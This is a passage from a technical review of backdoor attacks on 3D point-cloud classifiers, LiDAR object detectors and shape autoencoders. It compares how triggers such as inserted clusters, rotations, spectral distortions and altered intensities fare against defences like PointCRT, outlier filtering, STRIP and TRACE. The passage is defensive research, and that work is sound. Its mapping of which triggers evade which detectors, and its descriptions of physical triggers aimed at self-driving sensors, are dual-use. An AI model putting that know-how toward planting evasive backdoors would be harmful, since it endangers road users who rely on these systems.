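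The problem could also be how the researchers trained PointCRT's classifier. If they trained it only on inserted spheres, for example, it might not detect a rotation trigger. Feng and colleagues do not state which triggers were used for training.

Separate results for each type of corruption would help decide between these explanations. If rotation changes the predicted labels of clean shapes sooner in the backdoored model than in an unpoisoned one, that would support the second explanation. If retraining the classifier on rotated shapes raises the AUC to IRBA's level, the third is probably correct.

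### What training and filtering do to the same triggers

A trigger that avoids detection may still fail against simpler measures. The next table gives attack success rates (%), also from Feng and colleagues, for PointNet++ on ModelNet40. They applied the outlier filter to inputs at run time and the other treatments to the training shapes.

| Treatment | PointBA-I | PointBA-O | IRBA | IBAPC | SPBA |
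|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.87 | 96.68 | 98.26 | 95.58 | 97.97 |
| Random turns up to 10°, vertical axis | 98.95 | 7.66 | 97.69 | 95.90 | 98.22 |
| Random turns up to 10°, all three axes | 99.11 | 30.51 | 92.79 | 95.94 | 97.24 |
| Random deletion of up to 20% of points | 99.39 | 96.11 | 94.85 | 94.93 | 97.24 |
| Small random shifts of every point | 98.70 | 95.06 | 90.03 | 91.65 | 95.01 |
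| Outlier removal | 46.47 | 95.46 | 97.30 | 95.13 | 97.36 |

Random rotations almost eliminate the rotation backdoor, and outlier removal halves the sphere trigger's success rate. In every other case, treatment lowers the success rate by at most 9 points. The table omits resizing and moving whole shapes, which changed no success rate by more than 1.4 points.

Gao and colleagues likewise report that random rotation easily undermines the rotation trigger. A limit of 10° puts the trigger's angle at the very edge of the range that clean training shapes cover. A wider limit should be safer because correctly labelled shapes would then appear on both sides of that angle.

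Li and colleagues found that random rotation was effective only about the vertical axis. A defender should therefore use rotations that go well beyond any plausible trigger. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that random rotation lowered the trigger's success rate on DGCNN from 89.83 to 2.66 per cent, but it does not give the range of angles.

Feng and colleagues discount the rotation trigger's low PointCRT score partly because training with random rotations defeats the trigger. That reasoning applies when the defender trains the model. In their scenario, however, the attacker controls training and could leave out the random rotations. For someone who downloads a finished model, a 10° rotation would then be both the simplest of the five triggers and the hardest for PointCRT to detect.

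### How outlier removal finds a sphere

Outlier removal does not require control of the training. For each point i, the filter computes d̄ᵢ, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

d̄ᵢ > μ + ασ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages across the cloud. Feng and colleagues used k = 60 and α = 0.5.

The sphere in their tests has about 31 points. With k = 20, the nearest neighbours of a point in the sphere are all in the sphere too, so the point looks like part of a dense surface. With k = 60, at least half of the neighbours must come from the object. In an invented example where the sphere's points are 0.05 away on average and the object's are 0.5 away, d̄ᵢ rises from 0.05 to about 0.28. The filter therefore works best when k is larger than the number of inserted points.

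This may partly explain why published results for the same defence differ widely. Li and colleagues found almost no effect at the settings they took from earlier work, and a drop of about 8 per cent only when k reached 20. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports a success rate of 50.51 per cent for the sphere on DGCNN at k = 65. Gao and colleagues report that outlier removal eliminated the ball trigger.

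An attacker could respond with a larger cluster or, as Xiang and colleagues did, design the cluster's local geometry to evade such filters. A defender could then run the filter at several values of k.

The filter also damages clean shapes. If the average distances followed a normal distribution, setting α = 0.5 would delete about 31 per cent of the points in every cloud. It is hard to tell how much this lowers accuracy. For each of the five models, Feng and colleagues list the same clean accuracy with and without the filter, to the second decimal, which suggests that they did not classify filtered clean shapes.

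### Combining the treatments

*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* tested combinations of treatments on objects from KITTI street scans, adding one treatment at a time to the training. It used PointNet and a 5 per cent poisoning rate. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. MirrorAttack is a reconstruction attack by the designers of iBA and uses the same kind of autoencoder as iBA. SRBA shifts reflected intensity.

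| Treatments used in training | PointBA-I | PointBA-O | IRBA | MirrorAttack | SRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.91 | 62.76 | 74.26 | 86.05 | 98.68 |
| Outlier removal | 0.03 | 61.65 | 70.81 | 75.36 | 99.16 |
| Also turns up to 20°, one axis | 0.37 | 1.00 | 70.69 | 75.90 | 99.48 |
| Also turns up to 360°, three axes | 4.26 | 1.31 | 50.31 | 11.07 | 99.76 |
| Also scaling, shifting, deletion and jitter | 4.47 | 1.52 | 21.56 | 3.82 | 99.57 |

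The full combination disables three of the five triggers and weakens IRBA considerably. Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the unrestricted rotations, which lowered it from about 85 to 80 per cent for most of the models. A car never appears upside down in a street scan, so a defender might recover some of that accuracy with smaller rotations, but these might also leave more of the MirrorAttack backdoor in place.

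Bian and colleagues designed their reconstruction trigger to contain distortions over a broad range of frequencies, so its near-disappearance is notable. Gao and colleagues had found that IRBA still succeeded at least 47.5 per cent of the time under all their augmentations combined, more than twice the rate in the last row of the table.

SRBA is unaffected because all these treatments change or delete points, while its trigger is in the intensity values.

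### What the harder triggers require

SPBA resists every treatment in the first comparison, and PointCRT detects it less well than it detects the sphere, IRBA or IBAPC. However, the standard attack requires more access, because the attacker alternates between optimising the trigger and optimising the network. Someone who can only contribute a few poisoned shapes to a public dataset cannot use it. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* criticises IBAPC for the same limitation.

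The attacker also needs access when the system is in use. Feng and colleagues describe SPBA as purely digital, so someone has to alter the point cloud between the sensor and the classifier. Other triggers can be applied physically, by a pedestrian carrying a ball past a scanner or by someone turning an object by hand.

Making SPBA less visible makes it somewhat less successful. When Feng and colleagues doubled the weight of the penalty for moving points, the Chamfer distance on PointNet++ fell from 0.11 to 0.08 thousandths. The success rate fell from 97.97 to 92.70 per cent, and clean accuracy from 89.42 to 87.64 per cent. They do not report whether the weaker distortion also lowers PointCRT's AUC.

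### Even spacing

UAtt3D, which resamples a shape so that its points are evenly spaced, was tested against a different run-time detector, STRIP. STRIP superimposes clean clouds on the input and raises an alarm if the model's predictions remain confident. According to *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, UAtt3D resisted STRIP better than the comparison attack on both DGCNN and PointNet++. The evidence for PointNet++ is a plot without an AUC or a detection rate, so it does not show how many triggered inputs a defender would catch at a given false-alarm rate.

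Disrupted spacing seems unlikely to explain this result. The points of a clean cloud would fall between those of the triggered one and make its spacing uneven, but other ways of disturbing the spacing had little effect. When triggered clouds were resampled with four methods before classification, the attack on DGCNN still succeeded 93 to 96 per cent of the time. The rate was 95.55 per cent with random sampling, which should leave visibly uneven gaps. The only large drop was on PointNet++, where a method that inserts new points halfway between existing ones lowered the success rate to 66.15 per cent.

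The attack in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* resamples the cloud to even out its points, then fine-tunes it for the attacker's purpose. According to the supplement, the fine-tuning moves the cloud away from its normal place in the network's feature space, and breaking the even spacing is not enough to move it back. A superimposed cloud might succeed because it adds a second set of features, whereas random sampling only thins out the first. Superimposing a slightly shifted copy of the triggered cloud on the original could test this, because it would disturb the spacing without adding another object.

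PointCRT might detect UAtt3D better than STRIP does. If the trigger survives corruptions that normally change a clean shape's label, triggered shapes will have unusually high robustness scores, which a trained classifier could use to detect them.

### Altered features

SRBA, which shifts normals or reflected intensity instead of coordinates, also got past STRIP because the entropies of triggered and clean inputs had almost the same distribution. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* suggests that superimposing a clean cloud disrupts the trigger, so the predictions vary as they do for a clean input. Flagging high entropy instead of low would not help, because the distributions overlap. Grad-CAM also did not locate the trigger.

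The paper describes PointCRT in its review of defences but reports no test of it on SRBA. There is some reason to expect PointCRT to detect the attack, because most of its corruptions move or delete points, which would leave the altered features intact. A triggered object might then keep the attacker's label under corruption severe enough to change a clean object's label. The effect of corruptions that add points is harder to predict, because the defender has to give each new point an intensity or a normal, which could dilute the trigger.

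The paper also tests a defence aimed at SRBA, which adds Gaussian noise to the extra features of every point. With noise added during training, the attack still succeeded 73 to 82 per cent of the time on ModelNet10 and 83 to 84 per cent on KITTI when the trigger covered between 200 and 800 points. When the trigger covered all 1,024 points, success fell to 39 per cent on ModelNet10 and 33 per cent on KITTI. The paper concludes that the defence is ineffective, which is fair for the partial triggers but understates its effect on the full one. Noise added at run time helped only when it happened to cancel the attacker's shift.

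Normals are easier to check because they describe the surface, so a defender can estimate them again from the coordinates and compare the two sets, or discard the supplied ones. This should work whatever shift the attacker chose, although estimates are poor at edges and in sparse areas. Reflected intensity depends on the material, so a defender can't recompute it from the shape, but could still compare its distribution with that of clean objects of the predicted class.

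Such a statistical check may detect the standard SRBA trigger, which changed ModelNet40 shapes by a Wasserstein distance of 2.89, compared with 1.03 for the inserted sphere. This distance measures how far one set of values has to move to match another. A smaller version of the trigger reduced the distance to 0.73, and the success rate on PointNet fell only from 94.40 to 92.07 per cent, so an attacker would give up little to avoid the check.

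### Detected, evaded or not tested

The next table covers detectors that judge inputs or whole models without the training data. "Detected" means that a published test separated most triggered cases from clean ones, and for PointCRT that the AUC was at least 80 per cent. This cut-off is arbitrary, and the rotation falls just below it. "Maps" covers saliency maps and Grad-CAM, which provide visual evidence. "Not tested" means that none of the evaluations described so far covers the combination.

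| Trigger family | Position search | PointCRT | STRIP | Maps | CloudFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted cluster | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Rotation | Not tested | Evaded | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shear (NRBdoor) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Local bending (IRBA) | Not tested | Detected | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
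| Spectral (IBAPC, SPBA) | Not tested | Detected | Not tested | Evaded | Not tested |
| Even spacing (UAtt3D) | Not tested | Not tested | Evaded | Not tested | Not tested |
| Altered features (SRBA) | Not tested | Not tested | Evaded | Evaded | Not tested |

All five detectors found inserted clusters, but 23 of the 35 combinations of trigger family and detector are untested. No other family has been tested against more than two detectors. A detector that finds one inserted cluster may miss other cluster designs. *STONE*, for example, uses inserted spheres with several targets and was tested only against outlier removal. Yang and colleagues list further deformation attacks, such as MorphNet, that none of these comparisons include.

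### Weaknesses of the evaluations

Attack designers ran all the tests reported below the first row. They have good reason to show that a new trigger evades existing defences, and little reason to spend much time improving those defences. Feng and colleagues do not state which corruptions PointCRT used, which network it examined or how they trained its classifier, so a poor result might reflect the settings as much as the method.

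The outlier filter's effect can depend heavily on its settings. At k = 20 it hardly affects an inserted sphere, but at k = 60 it halves the attack's success. The supplement to *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* is unusual in testing a range of values. Attackers adapt more often than defenders do. For example, Gao, Xia and Pan designed their affinity attack to withstand corruption, but none of these papers reports a version of PointCRT retrained in response to a new trigger. The closest any of them comes to an adapted defense is the noise tested against SRBA, which the attack's own designers chose.

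Poisoning rates of 5 or 10 per cent may also make some attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. On PointNet and ModelNet40, IRBA succeeded 93.27 per cent of the time in Feng and colleagues' tests, which used 10 per cent poisoning, and 78.56 per cent of the time in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, which used 5 per cent. Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed, but the sphere succeeded about 99 per cent of the time in both. An attacker who contributes only 15 of 9,843 shapes may leave a weaker backdoor, which could also react to corruption differently from the backdoors in these tests.

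Results on synthetic shapes may not carry over to real scans either. In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, the rotation trigger succeeded 88 per cent of the time on the synthetic ModelNet40, averaged over six networks, and 78 per cent on KITTI. Objects in a street face many directions, which may make a 10° turn harder to learn and also harder to detect. UAtt3D succeeded 91.26 per cent of the time on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned objects, but the supplement reports its tests of outlier removal and augmentation on ModelNet40.

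Training also varies from run to run, and Feng and colleagues give only one PointCRT result per trigger, with no range over repeated runs. The 18-point gap between IRBA and the rotation is probably too large to come from this variation. The 5-point gap between IBAPC and SPBA may come from it, and the claim that SPBA is harder to detect is based partly on that gap.

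## Do these defences work on LiDAR object detectors and other 3D tasks?

There appears to be no published test of any of the defences described so far on a backdoored LiDAR detector. These defences are designed for one object with one label, whereas a self-driving car's LiDAR detector takes in a whole scene of around 100,000 points and returns a set of boxes, each with a class, position, size, heading and confidence score. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found new attacks on these detectors, but no method for recovering the triggers or testing the detectors' inputs at run time.

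Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe the kind of attack such a defence would face. They added a cluster of 1,000 points, about 1 metre in radius, to one car in each of 16 training scenes out of 3,260, and left every label correct. They then put the cluster around pedestrians and cyclists in test scenes. The detector, PointPillars, reported 63 per cent of the pedestrians as cars and missed the other 37 per cent. It reported 83 per cent of the cyclists as cars and missed 15 per cent.

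Parsons and Li argue that existing defences would not carry over, but they ran no defence experiments, which they call beyond the scope of the study.

### What counts as a changed prediction

A backdoored classifier can only mislabel an object, but a backdoored detector can also miss an object, give it a box of the wrong size, or report one that is not there. *MOBA* (2025) attacks detectors with a small reflective plate, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, on a car's rear window. In one version of the attack the detector misses the car about 95 per cent of the time, and in another it shrinks the car's box.

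Whether a triggered object is given the wrong class or missed depends on the confidence the detector requires before it reports a box. Parsons and Li also attacked SECOND, a detector that divides space into small cells. Raising the required confidence from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the share of triggered objects reported as cars from 47.5 to 25.5 per cent. Most of the objects no longer reported as cars were missed, so a defender should count both misclassified and missing objects.

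One way to do this is to redefine the margin used in the position search. Let s_true be the highest score among candidate boxes that match an object's class, position and size, s_other the highest score among nearby boxes of other classes, and τ the confidence needed for a report. The margin is then

m = s_true − max(τ, s_other).

Suppose τ is 0.3 and a pedestrian has s_true = 0.8 and s_other = 0.1, for a margin of 0.5. If a trigger lowers s_true to 0.2, the margin falls to −0.1 and the detector misses the pedestrian. If the trigger also raises s_other to 0.7, the margin falls to −0.5 and the detector reports a car instead. A badly resized box also lowers s_true, because it no longer matches the object.

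### Searching for a position

The search would look for a position that makes this margin negative for most objects of a class. The position must be measured relative to each object's centre and heading, because the objects are scattered over the scene.

Following the gradient to find a trigger's position is difficult in PointPillars, which sorts points into vertical columns, because a small movement doesn't change a point's column until the point crosses a boundary. Parsons and Li optimised their trigger on a different detector, 3DSSD, partly to avoid such steps. A defender has to search the model they were given, but could try a grid of positions instead. Positions every 0.5 metres in a space of 4 × 4 × 2 metres around the object make 405 candidates. Testing each candidate on three classes, with ten scenes per class, takes 12,150 detector runs.

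A single probe point may not be enough. PointPillars applies max pooling within each column, so one point directly affects only its own column. In Parsons and Li's experiments, clusters with a radius of 0.9 metres or less seldom made the detector label pedestrians and cyclists as cars, but the rate of these errors rose sharply at 1 metre. This suggests the cluster's extent matters as well as its position.

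The probe should also get sparser with distance. *MOBA* models a flat trigger of width w and height h at distance d as a grid of about (s·w/d) × (s·h/d) points, where s depends on the sensor. The number of points falls with the square of the distance, so a plate that returns 100 points at 10 metres returns 25 at 20 metres and about six at 40. Training the backdoor without this adjustment lowered its success rate from 100 to 69 per cent for both close and far cars, and from 80 to 30 per cent for cars at medium distance. A search that inserts the same number of points at every distance could miss a backdoor trained with the adjustment.

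The method for deciding whether a detector is backdoored also has to change. The classifier version relies partly on distance from the target class, but an attack that makes objects vanish has no target class. And the three classes in Parsons and Li's experiments give too few scores to fit a null distribution, so a defender would need clean detectors for comparison.

Those clean detectors might have many intrinsic backdoors. A pedestrian may produce only a few dozen points, and a dense cluster around the pedestrian could hide them from any detector. Parsons and Li's control experiment does not show what the cluster does to a clean detector, because both of the detectors it compared were poisoned. The second was poisoned with a random cluster of the same size, and it also misclassified or missed every triggered pedestrian.

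Parsons and Li reject trigger searches because these rely on a small, bounded input space and a trigger for each class. The detector by Xiang and colleagues already searches unbounded space, so the objection about input space does not apply to it. The objection about classes is more serious, but the margin above offers a way to score outcomes that have no target class.

The nearest experiments are on photographs. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ODSCAN, a trigger search for image detectors, on 216 backdoored models and 72 clean ones. It classified all 288 as clean. The attacks affected every object in the image at once, whereas ODSCAN searches for a local patch of one colour that turns one class into another. In 18 further settings, which included attacks on individual objects, its mean AUC was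 only 0.58. The trigger in *MIRAGE* is local and has a definite target class, so it fits ODSCAN's assumptions better than the scene-wide attacks. However, a LiDAR version of ODSCAN would need to search for a cluster of points instead of a coloured patch.

### Corrupting a scene

For a corruption test, a defender could give each box its own robustness score. They would corrupt the scene at increasing severity, rerun the detector each time, match the new boxes to the original ones by overlap, and record the lowest severity at which each original box disappears, changes class or changes size. If the corruption rotates the scene, they would have to rotate the new boxes back before matching them.

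A classifier may need 66 predictions for each object. Each corrupted copy of a LiDAR sweep tests every object in the scene at once, so a detector may need only 66 runs per sweep, regardless of the number of objects. At ten sweeps per second, that is still 660 runs per second of a network much larger than a classifier.

The normal range of scores depends on an object's distance. Deleting half the points leaves a nearby car with 500 of its 1,000 points but a distant pedestrian with only 10 of 20, which may be too few for the detector to find the pedestrian. The defender would need a separate normal range for each class and number of points. Parsons and Li similarly object that an outlier filter strong enough to remove the trigger would also erase the sparse returns from pedestrians and cyclists.

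When a trigger hides an object from the detector, there is no box to follow, so the defender has to watch for boxes that appear when part of the input changes. TRACE, a run-time test for photographs, combines this idea with a stability test (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*).

1. Blend the photo faintly with 30 different backgrounds and measure how much each box's confidence varies. An object created by a trigger keeps nearly the same confidence, while that of ordinary objects fluctuates.
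2. Paste small pictures of an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at many positions over 50 rounds. Near a trigger that hides objects, the detector loses the stop sign. When the sign covers the trigger, the hidden object may reappear.
3. Raise an alarm if confidence varies unusually little in the first test or unusually much in the second.

Detection confidence for ordinary stop signs also stays steady in the first test, so they behave much like an intrinsic backdoor. TRACE therefore excludes suspicious objects that look normal when compared with reference pictures of their class.

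Zhang and colleagues compared TRACE with Detector Cleanse, an earlier test for detectors, and with TeCo and STRIP, two tests for classifiers that they adapted to detectors. The table gives the average AUC over seven attacks on MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs.

| Method | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.849 |
| Detector Cleanse | 0.657 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
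| TeCo | 0.578 | 0.569 | 0.597 |
| STRIP | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.554 |

TeCo does little better than guessing here, and much worse than it does on image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to TeCo corrupting the whole image uniformly, without distinguishing objects from background. PointCRT also corrupts the whole input, so it could have the same problem with LiDAR scenes.

An attacker who controls training can weaken TRACE by adding a training term designed to evade it. For an attack that makes objects disappear, this term lowered TRACE's AUC to 0.58, and the attack still succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

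The first step of TRACE may be easier with LiDAR, because a defender can cut out the points inside a box and paste them into other scenes at the same distance. If a pedestrian carries the *MIRAGE* cluster, it will be pasted along with them, and the detector should keep reporting a car. To look for objects hidden by a trigger, the defender could delete one small region at a time and check for new boxes. Deleting points doesn't reveal anything behind them, so new boxes should be rare in clean scenes, though deleting part of a lorry might leave points that look like a car. No published work has tested either idea.

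### Activations and training labels

Activation clustering and spectral signatures need one list of features per sample. Parsons and Li point out that it is unclear what counts as a sample when a scene contains many objects, and that features for a whole scene would dilute the trigger. A defender could pool the features inside each labelled box and treat each object as a sample.

The small number of poisoned objects would still be a problem. By the calculation used earlier for spectral signatures, 16 poisoned cars among 3,260 would have to differ from clean ones by about 25 standard deviations to stand out, and by more if each scene contains several cars.

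The disappearance attack in *MOBA* deletes the boxes of poisoned cars from the training labels. These cars then belong to no class, so a method that examines labelled objects misses them. A more direct check would be to run a trusted detector over the training scenes and list the objects it finds that have no label. This would not catch *MIRAGE*, whose labels are correct.

A defender could also look for the trigger's physical signature. Parsons and Li propose building the trigger from reflectors bright enough to saturate the sensor, but traffic signs also saturate it, so a brightness threshold would cause many false alarms. Counting points may work better against a digitally inserted cluster. The published procedure adds 1,000 points regardless of the object's distance, which is more than a real object far away could return. A physical device would pass this check because the sensor would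 record fewer points from it at a distance.

Without the training scenes, a defender can still examine the detector's intermediate predictions. DistScan, the method that Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose for image detectors, runs the model on clean images and counts how often each class appears among the candidate boxes, before the detector removes overlapping ones. It compares these shares, P, with the class shares in the training labels, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

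JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical, and DistScan flags a model when the divergence exceeds a threshold. DistScan's average accuracy was 97 per cent in the tests where ODSCAN failed. That figure is optimistic because Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on those same models. The AUC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, was between 0.91 and 1.00 in those tests and averaged 0.87 in the 18 further settings.

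A LiDAR version would have only three shares to compare, one for each class. Clean-label poisoning in 16 scenes might shift these shares very little, and ordinary fine-tuning could shift them more. Parsons and Li's detector lost 6.1 points of average precision on clean scenes, and they attribute nearly all of that loss to fine-tuning. A fair test would therefore include clean detectors fine-tuned in the same way.

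### When the output is a shape

In a September 2026 study, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors that make an autoencoder rebuild any triggered shape as a target the attacker chose, such as a monitor. They did not test any defences.

It measures success by the Chamfer distance between the rebuilt shape and the target. On ModelNet40, with the FoldingNet autoencoder, this distance was 1.1 thousandths for an inserted sphere, 1.4 for iBA's reconstruction errors and 5.9 for IRBA's bending. Adding a training term that suppresses information about the original shape reduced the distances to 0.9, 1.0 and 5.1. The average error on clean shapes was about 5 thousandths in every case, so checking clean reconstructions would not reveal the backdoor.

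At run time, however, the defender knows the correct output, because it should match the input. If the network reconstructs a chair as a monitor, the distance between input and output should be far above the usual error. This check doesn't need a label or a trigger search. It would also flag unfamiliar objects that the network reconstructs badly, and it doesn't work for tasks such as completing a partial scan, where the output is supposed to differ from the input. Yang and colleagues report the distance from triggered outputs to the target but not to the inputs, so the size of the gap is unknown.

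The same comparison would expose the poisoned training data, because one in ten training pairs matches a triggered shape with a monitor. But in the study's scenario, the attacker may control training and the user may receive only the finished model.

The other defences need distances in place of labels. A position search could look for a probe point c that makes different shapes come out alike, by minimising

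Σ d(f(Xᵢ ∪ {c}), f(Xⱼ ∪ {c})) + λ Σ d(c, Xᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of clean shapes and d in that sum is the Chamfer distance between two outputs. The defender would not have to guess the target. There are no classes to compare, however, so they would need clean autoencoders to learn how alike the outputs normally become.

A corruption test could record the severity at which the output changes by more than a set distance. The output for a triggered chair might switch suddenly from a monitor back to a chair once the corruption breaks the trigger. IRBA may give a weaker signal, because in Yang and colleagues' examples the output changed gradually from the original shape to the target as the bending increased.

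The autoencoder compresses each shape into a single list of numbers, its latent code, which suits activation clustering. In two-dimensional plots of these codes, shapes with the inserted sphere formed a separate region, while shapes bent by IRBA lay among or near the clean ones. Clustering would probably find the shapes with the sphere but miss the bent ones. The added training term made the sphere's region more compact, which helps the attacker control the output but could also make the poisoned shapes easier to cluster. Yang and colleagues suggest using this latent pattern to audit suspect models, but they do not measure how well this would work.
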